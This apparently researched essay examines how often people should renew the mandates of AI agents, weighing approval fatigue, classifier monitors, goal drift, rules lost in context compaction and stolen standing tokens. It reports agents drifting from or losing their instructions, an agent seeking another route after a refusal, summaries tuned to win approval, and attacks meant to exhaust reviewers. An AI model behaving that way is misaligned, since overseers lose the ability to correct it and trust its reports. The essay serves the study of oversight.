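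Staging means the agent prepares changes and a human releases them. On Railway, changes to a project collect in a list and take effect only when the user deploys them. The user can discard individual changes first. The purchasing agent could likewise queue the suppliers it wants to drop until the next renewal. The manager would then see ten names together and might notice that all of them are local, which she could easily miss if she approved them one at a time. The drawback is that a bad supplier remains an active supplier for up to 12 more days.

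An agent can sometimes do the same job in a reversible way. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says models should prefer actions they can easily reverse themselves over those that would take the user work to reverse. For example, a model asked to clear out a mailbox should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. The purchasing agent could ask for a one-year contract with an option to extend.

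### How the US military limits autonomous engagements

Missile strikes are irreversible, so rules on autonomous weapons are a useful check on what a time limit can do for actions that can't be undone. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs and tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

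The directive sets no number of hours. The limit depends on the commander's intentions, much as OpenAI's shutdown timer depends on what the user and the model agree. The previous version limited time but not area, as Paul Scharre points out in notes for the think tank CNAS (2023). A smaller change matters more for renewal. The Department of Defense's earlier text required a weapon that couldn't finish in time to stop or "seek" more input. The new text replaces "seek" with "obtain", so a weapon that could arguably have continued after requesting input must now stop unless it receives it. However, Scharre notes that testing once had to "ensure" this behaviour and now only has to provide sufficient confidence in it.

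A time limit of this kind restricts how many strikes can follow from one human decision and how old the information behind that decision can get, but it doesn't make any strike reversible. The safeguards against a bad weapon come earlier. Except for certain types, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it goes into use. A substantial change to its algorithms or mission requires a new review. It is debatable which weapons these rules cover, since there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updated definitions.

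For the bathroom firm, this is an argument for using both kinds of control. Action approval lets the firm judge whether a given contract is sound. If the AI's power to negotiate also lapses after 12 days, that limits how many contracts it can negotiate under one set of instructions.

### Reversible orders, irreversible position

The best objection to the undo-window rule is that it applies to actions one at a time. The firm has 30 days to return each order the purchasing agent places with the distant supplier, so a manager who checks the latest orders will always find that she can send them back. Meanwhile the nearby supplier sells less to the firm each week and eventually closes the account, even though the agent never did anything irreversible. OpenAI makes a related point about long-running models, whose steps can each look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would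 have approved.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the firm should measure the window for the whole position the agent has built up, starting from the first order it moved. Suppose the nearby supplier will accept small orders for 35 days before it closes the account. The shift takes 14 days to stand out from ordinary variation, the manager needs 2 days to decide, and moving the product lines back takes 10. The longest interval the rule allows is then 35 − 14 − 2 − 10 = 9 days, which is shorter than the 12 days that suit any single order.

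I find no flaw in the arithmetic of that reply, but it asks for a number that may not exist.

The supplier is unlikely to tell the firm how few orders it will tolerate, and may not have decided. The firm can't learn this from a record of the agent's actions either. The rollback in *Task-State Governance* works only from the steps the agent has committed, so it doesn't cover the supplier's decision to close the account. *Revisable by Design* (2026) takes a somewhat broader view by defining a reversibility ratio for a whole task. But any ratio that counts actions separately would rate the purchasing agent highly, since nearly all its orders could be returned.

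The time needed to reverse the agent's changes also grows while it works. Yan and colleagues observe that delays in detection can let incidents accumulate before a human takes over. If the agent has moved so many product lines that switching back takes 20 days instead of 10, the sum comes to 35 − 14 − 2 − 20 = −1, and no interval is short enough. The firm can prevent this by limiting how much the agent may change between renewals, for instance by forbidding it to shift more than a fifth of any supplier's business without a new decision.

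The firm can also ask at each renewal how long it would take to go back to the old arrangement. Staff who deal with the suppliers can usually give a rough estimate. If that estimate rises from 10 days in March to 25 in May, the firm is running out of time to change its mind, even though it could still return every order placed that month.

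## Whether frequent renewal becomes reflexive approval

On the earlier figures, a manager who spots half of all bad orders must renew the purchasing mandate every 41 hours to let no more than one bad order in 100 slip past her. That assumes she still spots half when she has to renew it four times a week. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that frequent confirmations can lead people to approve by habit. If frequent renewals have the same effect on her, a shorter interval could leave faults running for longer.

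### One dangerous command among dozens

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use these prompts to refuse dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

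143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. It follows that 110 got past both. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

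In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and somebody who read every one would still approve nearly all of them. The planted command is better evidence, because the right answer was to refuse it. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than people are at their own jobs. Knowing that somebody was evaluating them may also have made them more careful.

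The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Even early in a session, 83% approved the dangerous command, so a long run of prompts in that session doesn't explain most of the failures.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, the kind the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed about one in six of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In the same article, the company wrote that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

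Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the gap may partly reflect who uses manual approval and for what work.

The 39% figure is the most interesting one for renewal because a mandate is more like a plan than a single command. People may well read plans more carefully than commands. But a user can also reject a plan because she has changed her mind or prefers another design, and little work is lost because the agent hasn't started. Unsuitable plans may also be more common than dangerous commands. Anthropic didn't test how many people would catch a deliberately bad plan.

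### Why people stop looking

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it in 102 students over 15 weekdays. Each day the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, and a warning listed the permissions each app requested. The researchers had told them never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos. The students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission.

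At the start, the students turned down 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design turned down 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance turned down 76%. The unchanging design explains the 21-point difference, since both groups could learn that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule.

Attention recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings, but it still declined despite the breaks on nights and weekends. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which the response in visual areas dropped sharply by the second exposure. Those exposures came much closer together than renewals would. A manager who sees a renewal form once a quarter may give it almost as much attention as the first time, though neither experiment tested a gap that long.

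Few experiments have varied how often a message appears. In one that did, as summarised by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) showed people the same dialog at four different frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change in its content to a third. Even so, people could still notice a change sooner if the message appeared more than three times as often.

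Code review is closer to renewal, because the reviewer looks at finished work and the habit can build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth and the last tenth, they rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

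Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The drop in comments fits both explanations, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Even in the last tenth, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, far below the 97% for permission prompts.

The more often a mandate is renewed, the less likely each renewal is also to contain a new fault. If a new fault arises every 100 days, about one in ten of a manager's ten-day renewals will contain one. If she renews daily, only one in 100 will, and on the other 99 days she will find nothing new however carefully she reads. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people make routine decisions by quick, automatic judgement and find it hard to switch to slower reasoning partway through a task. They add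 that overseers lose skill at the work as they hand it over. A manager who hasn't ordered taps for a year may no longer know what a normal delivery time is.

Refusing also takes more work than approving. The manager can approve the purchasing mandate by clicking a button, but to refuse it she has to stop the orders, write new instructions and explain the empty shelves. A strict lapse date adds to the pressure, because if she has no time to read the mandate by Friday, she must either sign it unread or let the agent stop. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. Their agents also looked for another route after a refusal, so refusing one request may only lead to another.

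Finally, a reviewer may relax because she thinks somebody else is checking. The manager may assume that the accounts department watches the spending and that a monitor would have raised an alarm. Adding a second signature can then help less than it should. In an invented example, two reviewers who each independently catch half of all faults catch 75% between them. If each relies on the other and catches only 30%, they catch 51% between them, about as many as one of them would have caught alone. This is a reason to give each signer a different part of the mandate to check.

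### A button that a driver can press while half asleep

Railways have long experience with confirmations at short intervals. Many locomotives have a vigilance system that stops the train unless the driver regularly presses a button or moves a control. In March 2024, a loaded iron-ore train near Port Hedland in Western Australia ran into the back of another at 12 km/h at 4:37 am, although its driver had kept answering the system's alerts.

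*Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2024) describes a system that flashed a light if the driver touched nothing for 70 seconds, sounded a tone after 75 and applied the emergency brake after 90. The driver answered four tones in the four and a quarter minutes before the collision but remembered none of them. The fourth answer came 14 seconds before the impact, when the trains were 47 metres apart.

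The ATSB blamed poor sleep, a dull shift and darkness, and thought the driver might have had a microsleep. It also explained that drivers get used to these systems and can press the button by reflex. In 1991 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported an expert's opinion that even a sleeping person can respond this way to a familiar signal.

A collision at Beresfield in New South Wales in 1997 happened in a similar way. The crew of a coal train passed a caution signal, acknowledged the vigilance system twice, and then ran past the stop signal. In *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) reviewed the system on similar locomotives, which required a press at least every 60 seconds. They concluded that a crew could operate it largely without conscious attention. The driver and his assistant had worked together for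 five or six years, and ATSB's report on the crash raised the possibility of each member of such a pair relying on the other to stay vigilant, but it found no evidence that this had happened at Beresfield.

According to the NTSB, the crew in a 2014 train collision in Arkansas had fallen asleep. An automatic horn kept the alertness device from working by supplying the confirmation that should have come from a person. A manager who told her own AI assistant to accept renewal requests would create the same problem.

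Accident reports leave out the journeys on which the button helped, so they can't show how often drivers press it without thinking. They do show that someone can keep confirming on schedule while paying no attention to what matters. Pressing the button is also much simpler than renewing a mandate. The button detects a driver who has collapsed or left the cab, just as a lapse date catches a mandate whose manager has left the firm, but neither shows whether the person who responds is thinking.

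How quickly people respond may reveal more than whether they respond. Before the 2019 Port Hedland collision in Western Australia, the train driver responded to alerts more slowly as the journey went on, but the system didn't identify the fatigue, Global Railway Review reports. A firm could similarly record how long managers spend on each renewal and investigate if a manager's time falls from an hour to two minutes. After the collision, the train's operator proposed sending alerts at random intervals and requiring drivers to respond in different ways, so that they couldn't rely on muscle memory.

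### Passwords that no longer expire

Many organisations have made staff change their passwords every month or quarter, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. The current US standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2025), forbids the organisations it covers from requiring scheduled changes. Its August 2024 draft, quoted on the blog The Wiert Corner, did require a change when there was "evidence of compromise of the authenticator", so a trigger has replaced the fixed schedule.

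The usual argument is that repeated password changes make people careless about what they choose. In a public comment on the guidelines, Singh writes that forcing people to replace strong passwords every few months leads them to pick simpler, more memorable ones. Changing "Taps2025" to "Taps2026" satisfies the rule, but a thief who knows the old password will soon guess the new one. Singh's comment contains no measurements. The standard itself is a judgement about good practice, so it's weaker evidence than the experiments on warnings.

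Frequent renewal suits website certificates better than passwords, because certificates are renewed by software, which doesn't choose weaker keys out of fatigue. Mandate renewal depends on human effort, so it has the same weakness as password changes. But a manager who renews a mandate properly can learn something from the review, whereas a user can't learn from changing a password whether anyone stole the old one. The trigger in the password rule also works only if somebody notices the theft, so it's a poor model for mandates whose faults stay hidden.

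### How long a fault survives a tired reviewer

The effect of reflexive approval on the interval is easy to calculate if the catch probability is known. Call it *d*, and let the interval be τ days. As in the square-root rule, a fault waits τ/2 days on average for the next renewal. If that renewal misses it, the fault lasts another τ days, and so on. The average number of misses before a catch is 1/d − 1, provided each renewal has the same independent chance of success. The average life of a fault is therefore

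τ/2 + τ(1/d − 1) = τ(1/d − 1/2).

If the catch probability *d* stays the same, halving the renewal interval halves the average life of a fault. But if *d* halves too, the average life becomes τ(1/d − 1/4), which is a quarter of the old interval longer than before, even though the firm makes twice as many renewal decisions. To keep faults from lasting longer, the catch probability at the shorter interval must be at least 2d/(4 − d). For instance, a manager who catches 80% of faults when she renews every 20 days must still catch at least 50% when she renews every 10.

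The next table uses invented catch probabilities that fall as renewals become more frequent. The last column uses the same costs and fault rate as the firm's square-root example.

| Interval | Catch probability (invented) | Average life of a fault | Renewals and harm, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 19.5 days | $417 |
| 5 days | 0.4 | 10 days | $120 |
| 10 days | 0.6 | 11.7 days | $100 |
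| 20 days | 0.8 | 15 days | $105 |

With these numbers, faults last longer with daily renewal than with renewal every 20 days, and daily renewal costs about four times as much. Faults last the shortest time when the firm renews every five days. But renewing every ten days is cheaper overall, because renewing every five costs another $30 a day in managers' time and prevents only another $10 a day of harm.

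A manager's missed faults justify longer intervals only if frequent renewal causes the misses. If she instead caught 60% of faults at any interval, the cheapest interval would be about 6.5 days, compared with 10 days for a manager who catches every fault. So a firm that knows only that its managers catch few faults can't tell whether to renew more or less often.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of action approvals. In one version, a simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of the actions. As Turan points out, the pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and the simulation contains no data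 from real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never rests, unlike a manager who has days between renewals.

If reviewers do tire like this, an attacker could exploit their fatigue. Google DeepMind has anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve something harmful, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The table probably overstates how well short intervals work, because it assumes that each renewal is an independent attempt to catch a fault. A manager who approved the lowest-price rule on Monday is unlikely to reconsider it properly on Tuesday. This matters most for daily renewal, where the average fault takes 20 attempts to catch. With renewal every 20 days it takes 1.25, so the result depends much less on whether later attempts are independent of the first.

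### Too frequent or too empty

Some designers would leave the renewal interval alone because they think the problem is the review itself. In their view, people approve without thinking, at any frequency, because the screen shows them nothing worth thinking about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

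Several findings support this view. Users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, before the prompts could have worn them out. Renewals of US national emergencies became routine even though they happen only once a year. In the experiment on when users should check an agent's work, most participants preferred several checks to a single one at the end, perhaps because each check gave them something specific to look at.

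But informative reviews can deteriorate too. The students in the phone experiment had passed a quiz on the four forbidden permissions, and the warnings named them plainly, but the students still accepted more of these permissions each week. Code reviewers can read the whole change before they decide, yet they left fewer comments as their approvals rose. The reports about users' files don't separate the two explanations either. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

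Shortening the interval can also leave the manager too little to judge at each review. The purchasing agent places about six orders a day, too few to reveal a gradual move to the distant supplier. With the 57 orders of a ten-day interval, the manager has some chance of noticing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review so that people can judge related actions together. Each daily report could show the whole quarter's trend, but then the manager would see almost the same chart every morning, and repeated exposure to the same thing produces habituation.

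A fuller report may not be enough for a good review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. One remedy they list is for the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the agent's. The bathroom firm's manager could write down what she wants from her suppliers this quarter before opening the mandate. She would probably list quick delivery, and would then find nothing about it in the agent's instructions. This takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

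It's also uncertain how much of the evidence on permission prompts applies to mandates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to take. It cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some people who stop reading prompts may therefore be saving their attention for moments they consider more important. They might treat a mandate renewal as one of those moments, or they might approve it without reading it.

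### An experiment on mandate renewals

None of these studies varied how often people renewed a whole mandate. An experiment could randomly assign managers to renew weekly or every four weeks. Within each group, half would get a bare form with the mandate's text and a button. The other half would get a fuller review, with a summary of what had changed since the last renewal and a request to write down their own priorities first.

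The researchers would then plant faults in some renewals, such as a spending limit ten times too high or a delivery rule that contradicts the firm's current policy. As in Anthropic's test, they would change only the text the manager sees, so that nothing harmful would take effect if she signed. The managers would know that somebody was studying renewals, but not that some had planted faults.

If frequency causes reflexive approval, managers who renew weekly will catch a smaller share of the faults than those who renew every four weeks, whichever form they use, and the gap will grow over the months. If empty reviews cause it, managers with the fuller review will do better at both intervals, and those who renew weekly will do as well as those who renew every four weeks. Both causes could contribute, so the experiment needs all four groups.

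If each manager encounters one planted fault a month, those who renew weekly will encounter a fault in one of their four renewals, while those who renew every four weeks will encounter one nearly every time. Any difference between the groups could then come from how rare the faults are instead of how often managers repeat the renewal. A second version of the experiment could plant faults in the same share of renewals at both intervals, and comparing the two versions would show how much rarity matters.

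The researchers would need about 80 planted faults in each group to distinguish an 80% chance of catching a fault from a 60% chance, or more if some managers are much better than others. The study would also have to run for at least six months, because managers who renew every four weeks would otherwise have too few renewals to get used to them.

A lower catch probability in the weekly group wouldn't by itself be an argument against weekly renewal. If the four-weekly managers caught 80% of faults at each renewal, the average fault would last 21 days. Weekly renewal would shorten that as long as its managers caught more than 29% at each renewal, though it would take four times as many decisions.

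The bathroom firm has only 30 mandates, too few for such an experiment, but it can roughly estimate its managers' catch probability. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test reviewers, and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, retraining or a change of duties. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. If the firm planted 20 faults over a year and its managers caught 16, the true catch probability would probably be between 56% and 94%. If they caught four, it would probably be between 6% and 44%. In that case, the firm should find out whether its managers catch more faults with a fuller review before it asks them to renew more often.

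## What is lost when renewal comes too rarely

If the bathroom firm lengthens the intervals because its managers approve by habit, the agent could keep powers that nobody needs any more, drift from its instructions, or go on following them after the firm has changed its mind. Its record may also grow too long for a manager to understand. Shorter intervals help with most of these problems, but they help least with drift, which can begin within hours of a renewal.

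### Powers that outlast their purpose

In August 2025, thieves copied customer data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Drift connects to other programs, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. A company approves each connection once, and Drift then holds OAuth tokens that give it access to the other program without a password.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated for Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used stolen tokens from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28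 August the investigators confirmed that the thieves had also got into a few Google email accounts through Drift, and advised every customer to treat any token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaign had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Larsen and colleagues give no age for the tokens, but Kolhe (2026) writes in *AI Security* that they dated from months earlier.

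The thieves got in by stealing standing access, which would have worked however well Drift followed its instructions.

If each connection had lapsed after 13 weeks unless somebody at the company renewed it, companies that had stopped using Drift before their last renewal date would have had no working token to steal. Those that still wanted it would have renewed and mostly lost their data anyway. Even weekly renewal would have left the thieves several days with most tokens, probably enough to export everything. The number of companies that renewal would have protected therefore depends on how many of the 700 no longer used Drift.

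Automatic expiry would have done little to stop the thieves, because they also took refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The passwords they found in the data would also have kept working after Drift's access ended, until each company changed them.

The bathroom firm could have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose it gave the purchasing agent access to customer files in March for a single promotion. The agent never opens them again, so its orders look normal, but anyone who steals its credentials in November gets the files too. A manager who renews the mandate as a whole will probably renew that access too. She would do better to review each power separately and remove any that the agent hasn't used since the last renewal, unless somebody gives a reason to keep it.

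### How soon agents drift

Goal drift is when an agent departs over time from an instruction that nobody has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's lasting goal was to hold shares in low-emission companies, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the models did at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 rounds, a history of more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of words).

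Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, so length wasn't the main cause. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, though most of the correlations they found for this weren't statistically significant.

Newer models stick to their goals more reliably. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran several newer models and the older GPT-4o mini in the same simulation for 30 rounds, with messages urging them towards a different goal. Only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

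A firm might respond to a bad quarter by renewing the mandate with a better model and handing over the old agent's full history. These results suggest the new model could pick up the old one's patterns of behavior. Giving the new model only the mandate's text and a short list of open orders is probably safer.

Drift can also be quick. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 tasks in a row. In one setting, the rule was to skip a repeated login check for speed, but comments in the code argued that skipping it was unsafe. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. The researchers wrote the comments to be persuasive, and many people would also keep the login check, so the result is weak evidence of how often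 agents drift in ordinary work. But an agent can finish nine coding tasks in a day, well before any weekly renewal.

An agent may also lose the rule. When its history gets too long, the software around it replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later made a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in view. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, and for the $100 limit the rate rose by 43 percentage points. Models mostly kept to rules they follow anyway, such as protecting customers' personal data, so the rules at risk were those specific to the firm.

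Chen used very short summaries, which made the loss more likely. In a separate test, models broke the rule 28% of the time with 15-word summaries and 7% with 300-word ones. OpenAI has also seen a long-running model forget instructions, so the problem isn't confined to Chen's scenarios.

Renewing more often is a weak remedy for this. Suppose the purchasing agent loses its spending limit one day after each renewal, and each renewal restores it. The agent then works without the limit for 90 days out of 91 if renewal is quarterly, and still for six days out of seven if it is weekly. Chen put the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Rules in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the software doesn't compact, didn't decay.

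Other kinds of drift may not build up with time either. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of 57 long coding sessions, reports that changes in an agent's manner could appear by the earliest point measured and then persist rather than grow. Renewal can limit how long such drift lasts, but only if the manager notices it.

### A shop run by Claude

The best-documented long deployment is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which the company set up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into discounts. Anthropic reports that when an employee questioned the discounts, Claude announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A manager who had renewed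 the mandate just after the announcement would have recorded the problem as solved.

A stranger episode began on the afternoon of 31 March. The agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then returned to normal, and Anthropic doesn't fully understand why. The episode lasted about a day, so a weekly renewal would probably not have fallen during it.

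Loss-making weeks became rare over the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits newer models and better tools, such as a display of each item's purchase cost, along with a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also gave the AI shopkeeper an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A firm that lets a copy of its purchasing agent decide on renewal should expect similar problems.

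Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that for months Luna did no more than issue warnings and arrange training. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. A shorter renewal interval would have helped, because the problem lasted for months and anyone who compared the policy with the attendance record could have seen it.

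*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely got out. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the agent's memory filling up, so a firm can't schedule renewals by predicting breakdowns from the length of the run.

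### When the firm changes its mind

An agent that never drifts can still end up doing the wrong thing. Suppose the bathroom firm's sales director decides in April to offer next-day fitting. Quick delivery now matters far more than it did in January, but the director has never read the purchasing mandate. The agent follows its instructions and keeps buying from the distant supplier.

If the firm makes a change of this kind once a year on average, at random times, the chance that a mandate is out of date by its next renewal is 7% with four-week intervals, 22% with quarterly ones and 63% with yearly ones. As with the lowest-price rule, checking orders against the mandate won't reveal the problem. Shorter intervals help a great deal, but only if somebody at the renewal knows about the change. The firm could ask the sales director to list what she has changed since the last renewal.

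But rewriting the mandate may not be enough. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds and then edited the original instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering did much better, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

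In another of their tests, models took over a portfolio built up for an earlier goal. Most put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. The purchasing agent could likewise place new orders with a nearby supplier but keep its standing contracts with the distant one. After a change, the manager should therefore check what the agent has done about existing commitments as well as its next few orders.

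### Two thousand orders in one afternoon

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, published a post called *On Running a Real Business* in the name of Luna, its AI agent. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Two dozen a day would come to about 2,200 a quarter.

The purchasing agent places fewer orders, but they still accumulate. If a manager sets aside four hours for each renewal, the time she has for each order shrinks quickly:

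| Interval | Orders to review | Time per order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | 6 minutes |
| 4 weeks | 160 | 90 seconds |
| 13 weeks | 520 | 28 seconds |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | 7 seconds |

At three minutes each, a year's orders would take her 104 hours, more than two working weeks.

She could read a random sample instead. Reading eighty orders takes four hours, and if a fault affects 5% of orders, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one faulty order. If it affects one order in a thousand, her chance is only 8%. Sampling is also bad at catching gradual shifts like the loss of the nearby supplier.

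Once she finds that something is wrong, she has to work out when it began. If the fault was sudden and she can tell a good week from a bad one, she can check the middle of the year, then the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on, finding the right week in about six checks. But the move to the distant supplier has no obvious first bad week. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes goal drift as emerging from actions that each look plausible.

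Mistakes also become harder to correct as later work builds on them. If the agent misjudged demand for taps in February, that estimate may have shaped the discount it negotiated in April and the warehouse space it booked in June. Correcting the estimate in March means changing one number, but by December the manager has to trace everything that depended on it. By then, the people who could explain those decisions may have forgotten them or left, and the agent's history may be a summary of summaries. This is a reason to distrust a single check at the end of a job, which most participants disliked in the experiment on when users should check.

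A rare review can end in reflexive approval too. A manager who renews a mandate once a year can't read the whole record in the time she has, and refusing would call a year of contracts into question, so it is much easier for her to sign.

If so, a longer interval can lower the catch probability as well as delay the review. Suppose she catches 60% of faults when she renews every four weeks but only 30% when she skims a whole quarter. By the earlier formula, the average fault lasts 4.7 weeks in the first case and 37 weeks in the second. These percentages are invented, but the catch probability is probably highest at some interval between a day and a year, long enough for a pattern to show and short enough that she can read the whole record.

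### The case for leaving the agent alone

Andon Labs is among the firmest supporters of long intervals. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the Anthropic shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. The company builds businesses that run without people in charge, so it has an interest in this view. But it intervened when Luna forgot the attendance policy, and people at the company reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out.

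One of the better arguments for infrequent renewal is that renewals interrupt work. If the purchasing agent stops for a day each time while the manager decides, it loses a seventh of its working time under weekly renewal and about 1% under quarterly renewal. A supplier's offer may also expire during the pause. The firm can avoid most of this disruption by holding the review before the mandate lapses and letting the agent keep working, but each review still takes the manager an afternoon.

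Capable agents also correct many of their own mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent, left alone, repairs one kind of error after five days on average. Even if the manager catches every such error still present at renewal, these errors last an average of 4.7 days with quarterly renewal and 4.1 days with renewal every four weeks. Errors that the agent repairs on its own are therefore a poor reason to shorten the interval.

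This argument gets stronger as models improve, and the results from Menon and colleagues support it to some extent. But self-correction requires the agent to have something correct to return to. An agent can't return to a rule that compaction has erased, or correct an instruction that was wrong from the start or went out of date when the firm changed its plans. Supervisors also can't count on agents to notice their own errors. The coding monitor described earlier rescued more failing tasks when it inspected every 3 steps than when it inspected every 15. Anthropic's shop recovered from its poor start with help from people, who replaced the model, improved its tools and rewrote its instructions.

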